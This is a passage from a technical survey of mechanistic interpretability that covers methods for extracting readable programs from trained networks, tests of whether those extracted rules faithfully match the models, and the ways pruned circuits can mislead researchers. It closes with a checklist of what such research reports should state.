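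| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These runs show that the link isn't strict. At least three models had short programs but didn't generalise, and at least three others generalised but didn't yield a program. Both measures use a cut-off of 90%, so some of these models may have fallen just short of it.

The five formal languages on which models generalised but resisted decompilation probably reveal a limit of the method. In all five cases, the model needed the division in layer normalisation. One language was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A short program for depth three surely exists, so the model either carries it out in a way that depends on the division or uses another algorithm. (For one of the other four languages, theory predicts that a closely related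 dialect has no program at all.)

D-RASP's main limitation is its lack of generality. It requires the older position encoding used in GPT-2, and Huang and colleagues tested it only on small models, each trained for one task. They doubt that an entire language model could be reduced to a short program, though parts of one might be.

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) gave a language model a summary of an attention head's patterns and had it write Python programs that predict those patterns from the text. They applied this method to language models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the heads with such programs increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by as little as 16% on average. Because the programs are derived from attention patterns rather than weights, they can predict where a head attends without matching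 how the head computes it.

### Transformer Programs

Another approach is to change the architecture so that every trained model is a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced the first models of this type. Each variable has its own block of coordinates, and each head writes to a new block instead of adding to an existing one. A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table with a single 1 in each row specifies which key matches each query, and the head copies the value variable from the nearest matching position. Other heads count matches, and the feed-forward layers act as lookup tables.

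Gradient descent can't adjust choices that are simply on or off. During training, the model therefore uses random mixtures of the options, and a temperature τ controls how evenly it mixes them. Without the randomness, two options with scores of 1 and 0 would have these weights:

| Temperature | Weight of the first option | Weight of the second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
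| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Lowering the temperature gradually, or annealing, turns the mixtures into choices. A fixed procedure then converts the choices to Python.

The learned programs had more than 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks, but only 76% on ranking symbols by frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, by over 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training, because it failed to find perfect programs for many tasks where they could write one by hand.

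Those figures measure accuracy on individual tokens, which can hide wrong answers. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, report that their best initial addition program got 75% of tokens right but only 2.7% of complete answers. They also found that making choices discrete can lower accuracy. At one point in training, an addition model with mixed choices got 90.5% of answers right, while the discrete program extracted from the same weights got 14.2%.

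A discrete program can also be hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues examined a sorting program of about 300 lines that relied partly on crude heuristics. One of its heads attended to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones. Lee and colleagues studied frequency-ranking programs of over 2,000 lines each. They could trace individual errors but didn't recover the full algorithms.

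Readable code helped the researchers repair a program that counts symbols. The program had passed every sampled test, but it answered six when given seven copies of the same symbol. The code showed that it counted to seven correctly but had no output label for seven, because seven was never the answer in a training example. After adding examples with larger counts, the researchers retrained five models, and all five answered correctly on every one of the 335,922 possible inputs.

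### From recurrent networks to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a hidden state. Their method, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), first searches for the smallest network that solves the task. It then uses weight symmetries to put the network into a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

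MIPS next searches the hidden states for discrete values. If a one-number state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. The values equal 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2, so the network is probably storing those integers. Other states form clusters that represent bits. Once MIPS has the integers or bits, it lists how each state leads to the next and uses symbolic regression to find a formula.

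MIPS produced perfectly accurate Python programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark excluded tasks that the recurrent networks couldn't learn, so the result measures only how well MIPS extracts programs from networks that have learned their tasks. MIPS needs hidden states that fall into discrete values, which rules out tasks with continuous quantities.

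### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) combines the designs of MIPS and Transformer Programs. In its Discrete Transformer, the internal state at each position is a list of single numbers. Attention heads only copy numbers between positions, and all other arithmetic happens in tiny feed-forward networks, usually with two inputs, and in a final weighted sum. The team gradually lowers the temperature from 10 to 0.1 while shifting from softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.

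Two tests then label the attention heads. A head has a fixed offset if its attention to the position a fixed number of places back, averaged over the validation data, exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. A head is a windowed extremum if the position it selects usually holds the largest or smallest value among the last few positions.

After annealing, a head gives almost all its attention to one position at a time, so its average attention to an offset is roughly the fraction of the time it attends there. A head that always attends one place back passes at any threshold, but with a threshold of 0.9, a head that attends elsewhere one time in ten could also pass, and the extracted program would copy the wrong number in those cases. The result also depends on the data. In a list that keeps rising, a windowed maximum would look like an offset of zero, because the larger of the last two values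 is always the current one.

For the feed-forward networks, Zhang and colleagues record inputs and outputs and search for a matching formula with PySR, a symbolic-regression program. One of their tasks is to decide whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and y, is 1. Multiplying out the extracted code gives approximately

0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.006

which rounds to x + y − 2xy, the correct rule.

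A formula that fits the data doesn't necessarily describe how the network works. The program extracted for the AND of two bits divides by the value of one bit minus 0.52, although the feed-forward network contains no division. The formula only has to be right for four combinations of bits, and many other formulas would also give the right answers.

Programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 of 24 integer tasks from the MIPS benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. The team had left out of the 24 any tasks whose rules their symbolic regression couldn't express. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

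Some of these programs are less general than they look. The program for running totals adds the previous total to the number nine places back. This works because the inputs always have ten numbers and the totals follow them. If the inputs had 20 numbers, the required number would be 19 places back.

The architecture also influences which algorithm the model learns. To find the larger of two consecutive numbers, the Discrete Transformer usually copied the earlier one and used a feed-forward network to add the difference if the later one was larger. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, the model learned an attention head that selected the larger number directly. Although both programs are correct, neither is evidence of how an ordinary transformer would solve the task.

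## Testing whether the extracted rule is the one the model runs

A rule can give the right answer every time and still differ from the procedure the model uses. The extracted formula for AND, for example, contained a division that the network never performs. To check for such differences, researchers measure fidelity, or how closely the rule or the reduced model matches the trained model. Many wrong rules pass the easiest fidelity tests.

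### From equal loss to unfamiliar inputs

The table lists seven tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Equal loss | Different mistakes of the same size |
| Equal outputs | Different algorithms with the same answers |
| Equal states after every layer | Rules that differ only on untested inputs |
| Averaging trained and reduced weights | Errors that the averaging dilutes |
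| Deleting the kept or the discarded weights | Backup parts, and parts that cancel out |
| Repeating the extraction on other training runs | A mistake that the method makes every time |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Different algorithms for exactly the same function |

Equal loss is weak evidence that the extracted rule behaves like the model. If the correct answer is 10, a model that predicts 11 and a rule that predicts 9 both have a squared error of 1, but the squared difference between their predictions is 4. Comparing outputs would reveal this difference, but a model and a rule that both solve the task will have similar outputs whatever they do internally. Subtracting the correct answer from both outputs and comparing the errors is more informative, because different algorithms are less likely to make the same mistakes.

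Lutz and colleagues compared the model's state with the rule's after every layer of the matrix solver, which tests the steps as well as the answer. The residual connection can make the match look better than it is. If a layer changes its input by 10%, a rule that makes no change is wrong by only about 10%, or 1% in squared error, so it is better to compare what the layer adds with what the rule adds. Restarting the rule from the model's own state at each layer also shows which layers the rule describes badly.

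Von Oswald and colleagues averaged the trained and reduced weights of their dynamical-system models. This tests whether the two sets of weights are versions of one solution, but it also halves any error in the reduced weights.

Deleting the discarded weights shows whether the kept ones are sufficient, and deleting the kept ones shows whether they are necessary. If two heads do the same job, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The effects of discarded parts can also cancel. If three of them add 3, −2 and −1 to an output, deleting all three changes nothing, but deleting only the first lowers the output by 3. *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal versions of such tests to published circuits. Synthetic circuits did well, but those discovered in trained models only partly met the criteria. Two of the circuits still worked about as well without 20% of their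 connections.

Repeating the extraction on several models shows how typical a rule is, but it cannot confirm that the rule extracted from any one model is correct, because a flawed method can make the same mistake on every model.

For the last test, the researcher writes down what the rule predicts on inputs unlike the training data and then runs the model on them. Even a perfect match doesn't show that the model follows the same steps as the rule, as Lange points out in a forum comment. Two models could both multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their intermediate states would probably differ, so this test works best alongside a layer-by-layer comparison.

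### Two rules that agree until the inputs grow

In the smallest matrix-completion problem, each block is a single number. The rows (1, 3) and (2, ?) must be proportional, so the missing number is 6. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 0, the matrix solver's update rule is

a_new = a − pa³

b_new = b − pba²

c_new = c − qa²c

d_new = d − qbac

and the prediction is −d. One version of the rule fixes p at 1/3 and q at 1. Another, like the published EAGLE algorithm, divides both numbers by the current a². If a is 1 in every training matrix, both versions solve every training problem in one layer. After that, c is zero and the prediction never changes. The versions differ in how they shrink a and b in later layers, but a version that measures a² only once, at the start, would match the fixed rule in every state. No test on the training matrices could then separate them.

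The table shows what happens when all the visible numbers double or triple.

| Matrix | Correct answer | Rescaling rule | Fixed rule, layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3), (2, ?) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 6), (4, ?) | 12 | 12 | 48 | 32 | 25.5 |
| (3, 9), (6, ?) | 18 | 18 | 162 | −5,022 | about 22 million |

The fixed rule overshoots and slowly recovers on the doubled matrix, and it diverges on the tripled one. The trained matrix solver, whose weights are fixed, has the same weakness.

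The test has to change a, because doubling only b or only c doubles the prediction under both rules. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that a linear transformer's prediction is linear in the query's input, so scaling only the query is similarly uninformative in larger models of this kind.

Normalisation removes this guarantee, so it is worth varying the query. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) compares linear-attention models with Newton's method as one coordinate of a test input changes. Among the models with layer normalisation, one with five layers seemed to do better than deeper ones outside the training range, but not inside it. In the first of the two regression papers, Hagiwara left queries from outside the training distribution to future work.

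Von Oswald and colleagues' single-layer model matched gradient descent even on unusually large inputs, but a larger model failed a similar test. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports on a 12-layer transformer trained on regression problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. The test changed the distribution of the targets but not that of the input matrices. How quickly gradient descent converges depends on the matrices, so a model running it should have stayed accurate. The transformer generalised poorly, which suggests that it had learned something other than gradient descent.

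### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested for this problem directly in softmax transformers in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained two-layer models to close brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements of brackets, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

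The second layer's only head looks for the most recent unmatched bracket. The team simplified its queries and keys by projecting them onto a few directions or by replacing each with the nearest of a few cluster centres. With only four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified queries and keys seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer ones that the model needed to generalise.

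The opposite happened when the team replaced softmax attention with attention to the single highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so someone studying it would have overestimated the original. This simplification used no data, so thresholding weights without using data doesn't remove the risk either.

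The team found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict Java code one character at a time. Simplified heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that seemed to copy names from earlier in the code. After the team simplified it, predictions of repeated names matched the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible gap, perhaps because surrounding code also gives clues about which bracket comes next.

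A later paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), offers an explanation. Networks can represent one feature much more strongly than another even when they use both, so a simplification that keeps only the strongest directions loses the weaker feature. In one small network, two directions were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly, but identifying a hard feature better than chance required at least four.

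### Many solutions to the same bracket task

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) also studied brackets in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, but questioned whether there is a typical solution. Their two-layer models, trained on strings with two types of brackets nested up to four deep, were all at least 97% accurate. The textbook method keeps a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open, and a head that imitates it would attend to the last unmatched bracket. Most of the attention patterns that Wen and colleagues found did not resemble this method, although Friedman and colleagues' models did.

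Among 40 models that differed only in their random starting weights, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test string was 2.20, not far below the 2.85 expected for random patterns. Fixing the first layer so that it gave only each bracket's type and depth reduced the difference to 0.24, so restricting the architecture can make the solutions much more alike.

The patterns can vary because the task requires only that matched brackets cancel. For example, each opening bracket could contribute a vector for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket could contribute the negative of that vector. After "( [ ]", the two square brackets cancel, leaving only the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round. A head that attends equally to every token can add up these contributions, even though its attention pattern contains no information about brackets.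 The team confirmed that models with uniform attention could learn the task with more than 99% accuracy.

The same condition provides a test that doesn't depend on attention patterns, because inserting a matched pair should not change the model's later predictions. Among models with the fixed first layer, those that violated the condition more did worse on strings about 16 times as long as the training strings. Adding a penalty for these changes in prediction improved accuracy on the long strings.

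Wen and colleagues also proved that if a random transformer has four times as many layers as a target transformer, and somewhat wider layers, then with high probability setting some of its weights to zero is enough to make it approximate the target closely. So two models with different functions can share any one pruned matrix, and a single matrix doesn't identify the algorithm. Reading the matrix solver avoided this problem because the update rule came from all the matrices together. But the theorem also implies that someone with enough freedom to choose which weights to delete can produce an algorithm that the original network never ran.

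### Readable circuits that may be unfaithful

Drori's February 2026 post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reports signs of this in language models. It describes a replication of OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

Drori trained a dense two-layer model and three sparse ones on simple stories. In the sparse models, between one weight in 64 and one in 500 was nonzero. The three tasks were matching "he" or "she" to a name, choosing "him" or "her" for the first of two people in a sentence, and deciding whether a sentence ended in a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as OpenAI had reported. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four reasons to doubt them.

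The pruning method could find a circuit even for a task the model had no reason to have learned. Drori changed the "he" or "she" task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit with about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate on this nonsense task. The real task needed only about ten parts, which is some reassurance, but pruning probably assembled the nonsense circuit from parts with other uses.

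Pruning can also remove important steps. When the original model chooses between "he" and "she", one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every word, so the lookup is gone. The circuit still gets the right answer because the remaining value parts respond strongly only to names.

Individual parts sometimes had different roles in the original and pruned models. One had positive values for male names in the original and negative values for female names in the pruned model. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

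The fourth test used new inputs. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him". Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender. The original model was right on 89% of mixed-gender sentences and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first name. Out of 100 pruning runs with different random settings, 77 reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender sentences, which means they relied on the second name instead.

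Layer normalisation may explain part of this. Deleting parts makes a model's internal values smaller, and the final normalisation then amplifies whatever is left. A few parts that each contributed a little to the right answer can therefore seem to produce it alone. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in one sparse model but worse in another, so normalisation cannot be the only problem.

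Drori also checked whether the circuits contained the 20 parts whose removal did the most damage. All the circuits scored poorly. Drori did not count this against them, because many of the missing parts had no clear meaning and might only keep the model's internal values within their usual range.

Drori replaced deleted parts with zeros because this usually gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI's researchers had used average values. Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even though the circuit for a simple pronoun would then have had about 100 parts. One commenter had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits and was surprised by Drori's result, but considered the changes in roles and attention patterns very clear. It is therefore uncertain how badly the published circuits are affected. Drori criticizes only the pruning method, not sparse training.

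Another commenter had seen similar failures in other work and attributed them to cancellation. In a large model, a researcher can choose to delete parts whose effects offset one another, and so get almost any result from the few parts that remain. The commenter proposed an adversarial test in which the researcher chooses which parts to keep, and an optimiser then chooses which of the others to delete to maximise the loss. In the earlier example with contributions of 3, −2 and −1, the optimiser could delete the 3 and keep the −2 and −1. It must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit noise to break even a faithful circuit.

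Commenters also discussed earlier studies in which similar pruning made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks. One commenter compared this to finding a usable screw by searching through random pieces of metal, which doesn't prove that the shape of a real screw is meaningless. That is a fair objection to dismissing all circuits, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular circuit came from the model or from the search.

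### Circuits that depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, had already found that small changes in how researchers delete parts of a model can strongly affect a circuit's score. In a forum post about the study, they identify six ways such experiments vary. Two of the three published circuits they examined, one that identifies a person in a sentence and one that completes documentation for code, were much less faithful than reported when tested more precisely. In the same month, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched the original tasks for the inputs on which these two circuits differed most from the full models, and both failed on those inputs. A circuit can therefore match the full model well on average and still differ greatly from it on some familiar inputs.

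Sheng and Fu's July 2026 study of models trained on formal proofs shows how much a tie-breaking rule can matter. They listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit, once for the dense model and once for the model with 75% of its weights at zero. They divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.666, about what two lists of ten give if they share eight heads.

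However, the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If every head had the same score, this rule would produce identical lists even for models with nothing in common. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on average.

They also compared groups of connections, which overlapped by 0.163, barely more than the 0.155 for random selections that favoured high-scoring groups. Two extractions from the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse model random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline.

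The ranking of training conditions by circuit size was more stable, but when circuits were chosen to stay within a loss limit, raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.08 changed the ranking.

The deletion test gave more direct evidence. Some parts of the circuits for multi-rule proofs were absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Deleting these parts from the sparse model reduced accuracy on the five multi-rule tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the matching single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The parts therefore matter for combining rules, though the study gives little reason to think that two models use the same ones.

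### Fewer connections without simpler decisions

If deleting weights simplifies a model's computation, circuits in pruned models should have fewer parts. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this in transformers that classify images by setting 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights to zero and retraining the rest to recover accuracy. The weights became more modular, meaning they split more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. Zhang's measure of modularity rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%.

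For each of 100 types of object, Zhang then looked for a circuit, a small set of parts that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image showed that object. Circuits in the pruned models had about a third as many weights as the dense model's circuits at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. The dense model's circuits used 15.0% of its parts on average, and the pruned models' circuits used 15.6 to 15.9%. Relative to their size, the pruned models' circuits for different objects also shared at least as many parts as the dense model's did.

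Several features of the method make this comparison fairer than most. Zhang required the circuits to reproduce each model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and compared them only at equal fidelity. To prevent the amplification that Drori described, every normalisation step had to divide by at least as much as in the full model. Without this limit, pruned circuits could look smaller than dense ones. The size gap also depended on the order of the training images. On 20 types of object, circuits from one heavily pruned model were 1.5 percentage points larger than the dense model's when the images were shuffled, and 6.1 points larger when all images of the object came first.

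Zhang's most useful control is a dense model retrained in the same way but never pruned. Retraining alone lowered the neurons' score for distinguishing types of object from 0.853 to 0.773, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pruned model, with 70% of its weights removed, scored 0.791, so its drop from the original model's score is not evidence that pruning made neurons less selective. Retraining without pruning also enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58. Researchers need the same control whenever they delete weights from a small model and then refit the remaining ones.

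A final experiment supported the circuits themselves. Zhang removed 70% of the dense model's weights without retraining, then restored the deleted weights in the circuit for one type of object at a time. This undid 93% of the total damage, whereas restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For example, removing the weights cut accuracy on American alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring those in the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%.

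These results concern models pruned after ordinary training, so they don't contradict the finding that models trained with sparse weights have smaller circuits. Zhang suggests that sparse training can organise a computation around the available connections, while later pruning only removes connections from an existing computation.

### What a report should state

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers state how they extracted and compared their circuits. For an algorithm read from weights, a fuller list would be:

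1. the task, the range of the training inputs, and how many training runs produced the same rule
2. which matrices the researcher simplified, the basis, the threshold, the levels, and any refitting
3. what replaced the deleted parts and how the tests treated normalisation
4. the difference between the rule and the model in their outputs and in what each layer adds, alongside the model's own error and the score of a trivial rule
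5. the separate effects of deleting the kept weights and the discarded ones
6. predictions for inputs outside the training range, written down before running the model
7. the tie-breaking rule and random baseline for any comparison between models
8. results for a dense model with the same retraining, if the sparse model was retrained
9. any other known rule that would have passed the same tests
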